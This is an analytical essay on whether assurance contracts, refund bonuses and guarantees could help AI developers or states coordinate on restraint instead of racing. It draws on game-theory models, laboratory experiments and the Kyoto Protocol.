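An, Li and Liu (2017) worked out a two-person case in *Assurance Contracts in Threshold Public Goods Provision with Incomplete Information*. The good costs 1, and each person privately values it at between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each chooses how much to offer and gets the money back if the two offers total less than 1. Without a bonus, the two people get the good with probability 2/9 in the paper's benchmark equilibrium.

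Now suppose that anyone who offers at least ½ also receives a bonus of ½ if the pair fails to raise enough. The probability that the good is funded rises to ½. Part of the increase comes from people who offer ½ for a good they value at less, sometimes as little as about 0.29, because they are betting that the other person will refuse and they will collect the bonus. If two such people meet, each pays ½ for something worth less than that to them, so a bonus can produce an agreement that its signers would rather not have.

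If the organiser sets the minimum offer and the bonus below ½, there is an equilibrium in which both people offer exactly the minimum, their offers never cover the cost, and both always collect the bonus. A pledge to restrain could fail in a similar way if developers were paid to sign it knowing that it would never take effect.

### Who pays the bonus?

In Tabarrok's model, the organiser pays the bonus and expects to recover the money from successful contracts. This is difficult when valuations are private. In the two-person example with a bonus of ½, successful offers add up to exactly the cost of the good, leaving no surplus to fund the bonuses. The organiser pays out about 0.21 in bonuses on average, around a fifth of the cost of the good, and loses that amount unless it benefits from the good itself.

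*Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets* (Liu, Li and Swallow, 2020) suggests that an outside patron could fund the refund bonuses. The paper compares this to the challenge grants that charities use to encourage donations, except that the patron pays only if the campaign fails. A government could promise a similar subsidy.

A slowdown in AI would almost certainly need a sponsor of this kind, because signers would be giving up revenue rather than paying an organiser. The sponsor could be a government or a foundation that valued the slowdown enough to risk paying for a failed attempt. It would also have to accept that, if the attempt failed, the bonuses would go to companies that were still racing.

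The bonus could be much smaller than a guarantee. A guarantee has to cover a large part of what a developer loses by restraining alone, which could be billions of dollars for a leading one. A signer whose pledge never takes effect hasn't restrained, so a bonus needs to cover only the cost of signing, at least when the contract takes effect only if every developer signs and each prefers joint restraint. If some would rather see the contract fail, or hope to free-ride, a small bonus may not persuade them to sign.

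### Do refunds and bonuses work in experiments?

Refunds have had mixed results. In an experiment reported in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986), each of seven people had $5 to keep or contribute. If enough of them contributed, everyone received $10, including those who had kept their $5. Some groups had a money-back guarantee, so contributors got their $5 back if the group fell short. In others, non-contributors received only $5 when the group succeeded, so everyone ended up with $10. The table shows the share of people who contributed.

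| | Three of seven required | Five of seven required |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 51% | 64% |
| Money-back guarantee | 61% | 65% |
| Enforced fair shares | 86% | 93% |

Dawes and colleagues concluded that the guarantee did no better than the game without protection, while enforced contributions did much better. They had expected this, because people who think the refund will persuade others to contribute may keep their own money and free-ride. The participants' expectations gave this explanation some support, though it did not account for everything.

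The thresholds in this experiment could be met even with two or four free-riders, so the experiment resembles the contract that needs eight signatures more than the one that needs all ten. It is a poor guide to what happens when every signature is essential.

Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) got a more encouraging result in *The Assurance Problem in a Laboratory Market*, where a refund significantly increased contributions. In their game, money above the minimum bought more of the good, so people had less reason to worry about giving too much.

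Cadsby and Maynes ran 45 experimental sessions with groups of ten students. In most sessions, each student could contribute any part of a 10-token endowment in each round. If the group reached its threshold, every member received a reward. The table shows how many of the 25 rounds succeeded for individual groups whose members could contribute any amount.

| Threshold | Reward per person | Successes without refunds | Successes with refunds |
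|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 7.5 tokens | 0 and 0 | 7 |
| 50 tokens | 11 tokens | 1, 2 and 6 | 5 |
| 50 tokens | 20 tokens | 1 and 9 | 11 |
| 50 tokens | 30 tokens | 1 and 11 | 15 |
| 75 tokens | 10 tokens | 2 | 2 and 3 |
| 75 tokens | 22.5 tokens | 0 | 10 |
| 75 tokens | 32.5 tokens | 4 | 9 |

Refunds helped in most of these comparisons, especially when the threshold was high, although each condition had only one to three groups. They also stopped contributions from collapsing. With a threshold of 75 and a reward of 10, the group without refunds contributed an average total of only 2.2 tokens per round in the last five rounds, while the two groups with refunds contributed about 74 and 66. Yet by the end of the game, the groups with refunds had reached 75 only two and three times, respectively. Their members were willing to contribute, but each apparently hoped that someone else would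 supply the last few tokens.

The evidence on bonuses is also disputed. Tabarrok's essay reports that Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing Fundraising with Refund Bonuses*, found in an experiment that refund bonuses increased the provision of public goods. Liu and colleagues say the same experiment found no significant improvement over ordinary refunds, except in some special settings and periods.

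Liu and colleagues' own laboratory results were more positive. Students in groups of five to seven could fund up to six units of a public good, and those who had pledged at least a minimum amount received a bonus if fundraising for a unit failed. The study compared five bonus schemes with ordinary refunds over 3,330 rounds of individual decisions, and groups funded the good more often under every bonus scheme. However, Liu and colleagues warn that frequent failures could leave the organiser with a deficit. They also tested the approach outside the laboratory by asking people to pay for a later hay harvest on a ten-acre field so that grassland birds could nest there. The results pointed in the same direction, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

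In *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) paid bonuses only to people who contributed early to a campaign that then failed. This worked about as well as offering the bonus to everyone and cost less, and bonuses could raise the success rate by 50% or more. A sponsor of a slowdown agreement could likewise reserve the bonus for the first few developers to sign, whose example might reassure the others.

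Letting people see who has already signed can help too. Erev and Rapoport (1990), in *Provision of Step-Level Public Goods*, had groups of five that needed three contributors to succeed. When people chose simultaneously, groups succeeded 14% of the time. When they chose in turn and could see earlier choices, groups succeeded about 67% of the time, although people were hardly more likely to contribute. Later players could see whether the group still needed them, so fewer contributions were wasted.

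Experiments give more reason to worry about unanimity than Tabarrok's theory does. In *An Experimental Analysis of Unanimity in Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, Banks, Plott and Porter (1988) let any group member veto the proposed contributions, and a veto returned everyone's money. Groups avoided a veto in only 13% of rounds. They achieved 8% of the possible gains, compared with 32% in an earlier experiment without the veto. Vetoing contributions after seeing them differs from simply choosing whether to sign. Requiring everyone to join has also improved results in an experiment on treaty-like coalitions. Still, it seems unwise to assume that people will agree just because refusing leaves them worse off.

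### The Kyoto Protocol

Until it took effect, the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, worked much like an ordinary assurance contract. Under Article 25, it would take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the European Union ratified in May 2002, the treaty would bind it to cut emissions only if enough others joined.

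The emissions condition was needed because dozens of small countries could have met the first condition without making much difference to the climate. A contract between AI developers would probably need a similar weighting, since twenty signatures from minor companies would do little to reassure a leading developer worried about two close rivals.

But weighting also gave a few countries a great deal of power. The United States, with about 36% of the relevant emissions, rejected the treaty in 2001. The other countries had about 64%, which was enough for the treaty to take effect. Without Russia's 17%, however, they would have had less than 47%, so Russia now had a veto. Japan, with 8.5%, could not quite block the treaty alone, but it could with Canada or Australia.

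In the 2001 negotiations, these countries used their position to win generous terms for counting the carbon their forests absorbed. Russia nearly doubled its allowance for forest management. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said Russia would move faster towards ratification. Russia ratified the treaty that November, and it took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

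In the ten-person example, if nine people have signed an ordinary contract, the tenth can cost them $180 by refusing. They would therefore be willing to pay almost that much for the last signature. Paying each signer a $5 bonus if the deal failed would reduce their combined loss to $135, which would weaken the last signer's bargaining position but not remove it.

Kyoto is better evidence that a trigger can protect early signers than that it can get reluctant ones to make sacrifices. Russia's emissions had fallen far below their 1990 level after the Soviet economy collapsed, so its target required little effort. The United States would have had to make real cuts, and it stayed out. The threshold was low enough for the treaty to take effect anyway, but this left a very large emitter without a Kyoto target.

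### After the trigger

Once enough parties have signed, an assurance contract offers no further protection against cheating. This is a minor problem for crowdfunding, because the site can collect everyone's money when the campaign succeeds. But restraint has to continue for months or years, so a developer cannot deliver it all in advance, and it may find racing more attractive once its rivals have slowed down.

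Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002 and promised that its emissions would average 6% below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. In December 2011, with emissions well above that target, it announced that it would withdraw, which spared it from having to buy credits to make up the difference. The trigger had protected Canada from being bound too early but could not keep it in the treaty.

Signers of an AI agreement could deposit money that they would lose if they raced. Someone would still have to detect the racing and have the authority to keep the deposit. The ability to check may also affect whether people mean what they promise. In *Levels of Information and Contributions to Public Goods* (Sell and Wilson, 1991), participants announced their contributions before making them. The correlation between what they announced and what they gave was only 0.10 when they could not check on one another, and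 a still weak 0.34 when they could.

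## How large must a guarantee be?

A guarantee of 5 made restraint the best choice in the two-developer game, whatever the rival did. Smaller promises can help too. Suppose a guarantee gives a lone restrainer *g* instead of 0, while the other payoffs stay at 10 for joint restraint, 7 for racing against a lone restrainer and 4 for joint racing. If *p* is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is at least as good as racing when

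10*p* + *g*(1 − *p*) ≥ 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ (4 − *g*)/(7 − *g*).

For guarantees up to 4, the right-hand side is the new critical belief.

| Guarantee | Critical belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 0% |

Each unit does more than the one before. The first lowers the critical belief by 7 percentage points and the fourth by 25.

At *g* = 1, a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or race is indifferent between holding back and racing. Any larger guarantee makes joint restraint the risk-dominant equilibrium. When *g* exceeds 4, restraint is a dominant strategy, because even a developer certain that its rival will race does better by holding back.

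These amounts depend on the payoffs. If racing against a lone restrainer were worth 9 instead of 7, the guarantor would have to promise more than 3 to make restraint the better choice at even odds, though just over 4 would still make it dominant. If a developer valued joint racing at only 1, because it feared a catastrophe, a promise of just over 1 would make restraint dominant. The guarantor can't observe these values, and developers have a reason to exaggerate what they would lose.

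A small guarantee can also cost more than a large one. Suppose *g* is 2, developer A gives B a 45% chance of restraining, and B gives A a 35% chance. A restrains, B races, and the guarantor pays 2. If the guarantor had promised each of them just over 4, both would have restrained and it would have paid nothing.

### Why even odds matter

One half matters as a target, even though real developers rarely hold exactly even odds, because small doubts about the payoffs can change the result a great deal, as van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. The simple game assumes that both sides know every payoff exactly, and know that the other does too. In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities, and each player gets a slightly inaccurate private estimate of them. With two players and two choices, as the inaccuracy shrinks towards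 zero, players who keep ruling out bad choices end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Suppose the developers are unsure how much the next model will earn. Racing pays an extra *x*, which could be anything from −5 to 5, so the payoffs from racing are 7 + *x* and 4 + *x*. Whatever the rival does, racing is best if *x* is above 3 and restraint is best if *x* is below −4. If *x* is between those values and everyone knows it, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria.

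Each developer now has its own estimate of *x*. A developer whose estimate is just below 3 would restrain if it were sure its rival would too. But the rival's estimate is as likely to be higher as lower, so there is nearly an even chance that it is above 3 and that the rival will race. At those odds, racing is much better. A developer with a slightly lower estimate therefore expects a rival with a higher estimate to race, and races too. The same argument works upwards from −4, where restraint is certain. The two arguments meet at *x* = −0.5, where restraint and racing are equally good at even odds. Both developers therefore race whenever *x* is clearly above −0.5, including in the original game, where *x* is 0.

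A guarantee of *g* moves the meeting point to (*g* − 1)/2, as long as *g* is below 7. If all values of *x* are equally likely, the developers race in about 55% of cases without a guarantee, 50% with a guarantee of 1, and 40% with a guarantee of 3. However large the guarantee, they race whenever *x* is above 3, which is a fifth of all cases, because each would then race even if it were sure the other would hold back.

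The percentages are only illustrative, and the argument makes strong assumptions about the developers, who must follow many steps of reasoning and believe that the extreme values of *x* are possible. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, found that small doubts still leave a single outcome when there are many players and choices, but which one may depend on fine details of the doubts.

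### How contract terms change the risk of a run

The Diamond–Dybvig model shows that a bank run is possible but not how likely it is. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, derive the likelihood by assuming that the bank's long-term investment may fail and that each depositor gets a slightly inaccurate private signal of its prospects. Patient depositors withdraw if their signal is below a threshold and wait if it is above. When prospects are very poor, withdrawing is best even if the others wait. Between that point and the threshold, depositors withdraw only because they expect others to, so the run is a panic even though bad news triggered it.

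Goldstein and Pauzner proved that the threshold rises with the amount the bank promises to people who withdraw early. Diamond's bank can illustrate the size of the effect. As before, 25 of its 100 depositors need their money early, but now each invested dollar becomes $2 if the investment succeeds and nothing if it fails. For simplicity, suppose also that depositors care only about their average payout, not risk.

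| Early payment per $1 deposited | Withdrawing is best even if others wait when the chance of success is below | Patient depositors run when the chance of success is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| $1.05 | 53% | 66% |
| $1.10 | 57% | 80% |
| $1.15 | 61% | 95% |

If the bank pays $1.10 to people who withdraw early, everyone runs when the investment has a 70% chance of success, even though each person would do better to wait if the others waited. Lowering the payment to $1.05 prevents that run, but not a run when the chance is 60%. Panics disappear only at $1, when the bank no longer gives extra help to people who need their money early. Goldstein and Pauzner concluded that a bank should usually pay more than $1 and accept some panics. Elamin, in *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment*, disputes their account of the best contract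 and finds that the best one might not be prone to runs.

Goldstein and Pauzner left deposit insurance to later research, but partial cover should also lower the threshold. Depositors who wait while others run get more back, so it takes worse news to start a run. Some runs remain unless the cover is large enough to make waiting the best choice whenever the investment is worth keeping. This could help explain why covering 75% of deposits did not stop panics in Madiès's experiment. Similarly, a partial guarantee for AI developers could keep them from racing over a rumour of a rival's progress but fail after a real breakthrough.

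### Insuring developers unequally

A guarantor need not promise everyone the same amount. In the two-developer game, it could promise A just over 4 and B nothing. A would then choose restraint whatever B did. B could work this out and would then choose restraint too, since it would get 10 instead of 7.

Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, studied offers of this kind, which economists call "divide and conquer". Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, gives an example with two people. Each person loses 1 if both act, 2 if they act alone, and nothing if they don't act. Paying each person 1 for acting makes joint action an equilibrium, but neither acting is still an equilibrium too. Paying one person slightly more than 2 and the other slightly more than 1 removes the equilibrium in which neither acts. The better-paid person will act whatever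 the other does, so the other knows they won't be acting alone.

With three developers, the reasoning has one more step. Suppose racing always yields a payoff of 4, while the payoff from restraint depends on how many rivals also hold back.

| Rivals that restrain | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| One | 3 | 4 |
| Two | 10 | 4 |

Everyone restraining and everyone racing are both equilibria. To rule out a race, somebody must be willing to restrain alone. A guarantor that treats all three equally has to promise each a top-up of just over 4.

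It could instead rank them. It would promise A just over 4 if A restrains alone, with a smaller top-up if one rival joins, so that A always ends up with more than 4. It would promise B just over 1 if exactly one rival restrains, and it would promise C nothing.

A chooses restraint whatever the others do. B knows this, so it expects at least 3 from restraint, and its top-up raises that to just over 4 even if C races. C can therefore expect both rivals to choose restraint, and it gets 10 by joining them. The largest top-ups promised add up to just over 5, compared with just over 12 under equal treatment.

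The saving is smaller than it looks, because the promises can't all fall due at once. Suppose the guarantor also pays only enough under equal treatment to raise a restrainer's payoff just above 4. A developer that restrains alone can then claim just over 4. If two restrain, each can claim just over 1, and if all three do, none can claim anything. The largest possible bill is therefore just over 4, the same as in the ranked scheme. Ranking would save money mainly if the guarantor had to set aside a separate reserve for each promise.

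Ranking also makes B and C rely on the reasoning of the developers before them. With a top-up of 1.1, B gets 4.1 if it restrains along with A while C races, but nothing if A races too. If B expects C to race, it must be about 98% sure that A will restrain before restraint is worthwhile. Raising the top-up to 2 would lower this to 80%. If C is sure that A will restrain but unsure about B, it needs only a one-in-seven chance that B will restrain. Under equal treatment, each developer has to trust only the guarantor. Since the largest possible bill is about the same under both designs, equal treatment looks like the better one for a pure guarantee.

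Ranking saves much more when the organiser has to pay even if everyone cooperates. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) studies workers on a joint project who earn a bonus if it succeeds. In an example with three almost identical workers, each worker's effort costs about 1, and each worker who slacks halves the project's chance of success. The cheapest public scheme that guarantees effort from everyone offers bonuses of about 8, 4 and 2, or 14 in total. Equal bonuses would have to be about 8 each, or 24 in total.

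This approach can make sense even for an organiser who does not expect the worst. In *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, Chan (2025) found that in a large class of problems, ranked offers remain the best choice for any organiser who is at least as pessimistic as a certain standard. With two players and two choices, that standard amounts to risk dominance. Chan also notes that an organiser can usually leave only one equilibrium easily when a contract can depend on what other people do. A guarantee is a contract of this kind, unlike an unconditional subsidy for restraint.

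If an organiser does rank developers, theoretical results conflict on who should come first. Halac describes a firm raising money from two investors, one with twice as much capital as the other. Giving the larger investor the stronger assurance is cheaper, because a large investment does more to reassure the smaller investor. For public goods, however, Chan finds that the strongest assurance should go to whoever values the good least, however important their contribution. Restraint is closer to a public good, but applying Chan's rule would give every developer a reason to claim that it cared little about a slowdown.

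The ranking would probably have to be public, since B's confidence depends on knowing what the guarantor promised A. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021) found in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* that a firm making secret offers can do better by paying identical workers equally and leaving each unsure of their rank. This advantage disappears if workers can prove their terms to one another, as developers trying to reassure their rivals would want to do.

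It would help more if developers could see each other's choices. Winter found that the organiser can pay less when people act in sequence. In the three-developer game, suppose A restrains first, B sees this and restrains, and C chooses last. C will restrain because it prefers 10 to 4, B can foresee C's choice, and A can foresee both. In theory they need no guarantee, but A has to be confident that B and C have these payoffs and will see that A has stopped.

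### Do people respond to changed payoffs?

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested these predictions in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*. Participants in groups of 15 chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it. In some sessions everyone knew the exact size of the risky payment, and in others each person saw a slightly inaccurate private estimate of it. Most people chose the risky option once its payment passed some threshold, and a higher safe payment raised that threshold, as theory predicts. But they chose it more often than the global-games solution implies, and whether the information was public or private made only a modest difference. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the predicted effects better than the exact thresholds, though Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, cites later experiments as strong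 support for the approach.

Large groups can settle on the worst equilibrium even when everyone would gain from a better one. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly choose a number from 1 to 7. Each person's earnings rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell with their own number. Each person earned $1.30 per round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a person who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. Hardly anyone started at 1, yet within ten rounds the lowest choice was 1 in every group.

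The researchers then removed the cost of choosing a high number. Much as under a full guarantee, no one could now end up worse off by choosing 7 than by choosing a lower number, and most people moved to 7. When the cost returned, the groups fell back to 1. Most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7 even with the cost in place, which is more encouraging for a race between two leading developers than for one between many.

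Brandts and Cooper (2006) found a more lasting effect in *A Change Would Do You Good*. Groups of four played a similar game in which each member chose how hard to work and earned a bonus that depended on the lowest effort in the group. With a low bonus, most groups fell to low effort. The researchers then raised the bonus rate from 6 to 8, 10 or 14. At the original rate, the highest effort paid more on average than the lowest only if the chance that all three others would work hard was above 83%. The higher rates lowered that threshold to 63%, 50% or 36%. Effort rose, but large increases in the bonus worked no better than small ones. Once a group had reached high effort, cutting the bonus had little effect.

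A temporary payment might therefore be enough to move a small group to joint restraint and keep it there. But the evidence is indirect, because the bonus rewarded success and did nothing for a person whose colleagues failed to cooperate. In the experiment closest to a full guarantee, which had 14 to 16 people, cooperation collapsed when the protection ended.

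## Can a guarantee fix the race between AI developers?

A guarantee can help if developers race because they fear being left behind. It does much less if they race to get ahead while others hold back. A developer that feared being left behind would stop if it knew for certain that its rivals had stopped. One that wanted to get ahead would keep racing, so it would have no loss for the guarantee to cover.

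### Adding temptation to the game

In the two-developer game, a developer that raced while the other held back got 7, less than the 10 it would have got if both had held back. Suppose the 7 becomes 12, perhaps because the first company to build a much better model could take most of the market. Let *g* be the guarantee.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10 | *g* |
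| **Race** | 12 | 4 |

Joint restraint is no longer an equilibrium, because either developer would gain 2 by switching to racing. If *g* is below 4, this is the prisoner's dilemma, and both developers end up with 4.

A guarantee above 4 changes what the developers do. If it is 5, a developer prefers restraint when its rival races (5 rather than 4), but still prefers racing when its rival restrains (12 rather than 10). This is a game of chicken, in which each does best by doing the opposite of the other. In both equilibria where neither randomises, one developer races and gets 12 while the other restrains and collects 5. The guarantor therefore has to pay in both, whereas a trusted guarantee of 5 would cost it nothing in the assurance game.

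In another equilibrium, both developers randomise. With a guarantee of 5, each restrains a third of the time, so both restrain only one time in nine. Raising the guarantee to 8 increases that to four times in nine, but the guarantor still has to pay in another four of every nine cases. No guarantee of this kind, however large, can make it an equilibrium for both developers to always restrain, because it pays nothing to a developer whose rival also restrains.

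A charge on racing would reduce the temptation directly. If every developer that raced had to pay 3, racing would bring 9 if the rival held back and 1 if the rival also raced. This would restore the assurance game, and a guarantee of just over 1 would then make restraint dominant. Sharing the winner's gains could have a similar effect. In the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, enforced fair shares raised contributions far more than a money-back guarantee did, which also suggests that removing fear is often not enough.

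### How the danger changes the game

Whether developers are in the first game or the second depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows this with a simple model of two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. The first country to develop it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Countries that go at the same pace have equal chances of being first, but a country that holds back while the other races has a smaller chance, *x*. If either races, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

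Racing against a restrainer pays when

(½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 30%. The left-hand side is then 16, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the danger lowers each country's payoff by 10, and in an assurance game if it lowers each payoff by 20.

| | Danger costs 10 | Danger costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60 | 60 |
| Race against a restrainer | 66 | 56 |
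| Both race | 50 | 40 |
| Restrain alone | 34 | 24 |

In both columns, a country loses 16 by restraining when its rival races, so the fear of falling behind is equally strong in the two games. A guarantee of just over 16 would remove that fear in either game. Both countries would then restrain in the second game, but the first would become a game of chicken, in which they would not both restrain. Proving that developers are afraid of falling behind is therefore not enough to show that a guarantee would work.

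Restraint in this model means developing AGI at a normal pace, and one of the two countries always succeeds. The model also assumes that both countries assess the danger the same way.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) also considers whether a second racer makes things worse. Two players each decide whether to launch recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design better successors. A player who launches gains a benefit of 1 but causes some expected damage to both players. The table extends his examples to cover each level of damage, both when a second racer makes things worse and when it does not.

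| Damage from one launch | A second launch does as much damage again | A second launch adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | Both launch, and both gain | Both launch, and both gain |
| ¾ | Prisoner's dilemma | Both launch, and both gain |
| 1½ | Neither launches | Assurance game |

A guarantee is useful only in the bottom-right case. Conitzer compares this case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other might as well light some too, since holding back won't save the house. If instead each launch adds enough danger, a player that takes the danger seriously will hold back without any promise from its rival. Conitzer suspects that the truth is somewhere between the two columns.

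Models in which companies can watch each other and respond over time give similar results. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), when the risk is low compared with the profits, a company keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop only if its rival stops. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. Constant racing is an equilibrium unless the risk is high, and holding to a safer pace is an equilibrium unless the risk is low, so both are possible in between. A guarantee would be most useful in that middle range.

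Timing can also create a temptation that is absent from the basic game. *Racing to Ruin* finds that if companies take a while to notice that a rival has stopped, each may want to stop second. A company can prefer joint restraint and still hope for a few more months of progress before it joins in.

### The Leuven model

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine a race between two states to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically important tasks. Most of the researchers work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, or the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

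The model has four parameters: how far the leading state is ahead, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of a superintelligence (measured against a safe win worth 1), and technological uncertainty. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both sides. A state that holds back never causes one.

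Four outcomes are possible, and a guarantee would do something different in each.

| Outcome | What the states do | What a guarantee would do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both restrain | Nothing, since neither needs it |
| Trust | Both restrain or both race, depending on what they expect | Remove the fear that leads to racing |
| Subversion | The leader restrains and the follower races | Pay the leader for what it would do anyway |
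| Preemption | Both race | Persuade one side to restrain while the other races |

For two equally advanced states, the paper's formulas give the following boundaries under the three settings that it plots.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Preemption if losing control costs less than | Safe Harmony if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

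The range where trust matters lies between the two boundaries. In the first row, a guarantee could help states that think losing control would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. More uncertainty makes restraint easier but narrows this range, because states become willing to hold back alone at a lower level of worry.

A large lead can create a different problem, in which the leader restrains but the follower races. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is 0.1, and the leader would win about 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. The follower then races alone when the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6. It is so likely to lose if both states restrain that it accepts the danger for a better chance of winning.

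In a September 2026 column in The New Indian Express, the policy writer Aditya Sinha argued that Amodei's plan assumes this situation. The plan relies on chip export controls to hold China back, whereas in the model the follower stops only when it takes the danger more seriously. The formulas partly support Sinha. Doubling the lead makes the follower slightly more determined to race, but cuts its chance of beating a leader that shows restraint from about 38% to 8%. Export controls could therefore make a catastrophe less likely without persuading anyone to stop.

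In the model, a state that pauses can still win the race, so the results apply better to a choice between careful and hasty development than to a complete halt. Roussel and colleagues describe the uncertainty parameter as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one state always builds superintelligence, so the parameter mainly controls how much luck affects who wins.

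### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more confident conclusion, that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake. The usual argument for an American Manhattan Project to build it first assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against racing.

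If a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, for example by bombing its data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A system powerful enough to defeat an army would threaten its owner if it escaped control, and if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer joint restraint and would race only if they expected their rivals to. They call this a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game.

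If the payoffs in their example are read in the order that fits their argument, a developer gets 10 when both restrain, 2 when it races and its rival restrains, 1 when both race, and 0 when it restrains alone. Restraint is then the better choice if the developer thinks its rival is more than 1/9 (about 11%) likely to restrain, so even weak evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough.

In another, much less reassuring example from the same paper, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and a coup at home to the 10%. If these raised the total risk of building to 50%, a 50% chance of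 Chinese restraint would be enough. Their case for cooperation therefore depends on the size of those extra risks, which they don't estimate.

The two papers disagree most clearly about the winner's advantage. In the Leuven model, a bigger advantage makes racing more attractive. Katzke and Futerman think that a decisive advantage also makes war and loss of control more likely, so a bigger advantage brings more danger. The Leuven model could be adjusted for this by raising the cost of catastrophe along with the winner's advantage. For equally advanced states with uncertainty of 0.1, increasing the winner's advantage from 0.7 to 1 raises the upper limit of Preemption by about 0.8, so the cost of catastrophe would have to rise by more than that to make joint restraint easier to sustain.

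Katzke and Futerman say that an advantage that grew gradually would probably not be decisive, because other states could keep up. Their argument therefore doesn't cover companies competing for customers or states that want a steady economic lead.

Katzke and Futerman see the race as a problem of trust, but they doubt that promises could solve it and put more faith in verification. Money is of little use to a government that expects to be conquered. They write that when survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs enough.

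### Are developers afraid or tempted?

The best direct evidence of fear comes from two chief executives who have answered something very close to the test question. According to *Racing to Ruin*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Both answers fit the assurance game, as far as public statements can be trusted.

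What developers say about the danger also supports this reading. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before racing against a restrainer stops paying. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, the threshold is

*W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible.

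The formula doesn't include the harm from losing to a rival, which counters the common argument that the United States must race because a Chinese victory would be so terrible. That harm still affects how much a developer must trust its rival before holding back makes sense. Suppose winning is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth −9 and the probability of catastrophe is 20%. The critical belief is 44% if losing is worth −1 and 62% if losing is worth −3. Greater harm from losing therefore makes a guarantee more valuable, but it doesn't turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

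The strongest argument that developers would be tempted to defect is that a lead becomes more valuable when others hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that arms control would be extremely unstable if a lead of a few months could be permanent. A state could break the agreement and secure its advantage before anyone could respond. In June 2026 Anthropic also remarked on the incentive to defect quietly. In a pure assurance game, a developer would have no such incentive while it trusted the others to hold back, so the remark suggests Anthropic expected at least some parties to be tempted.

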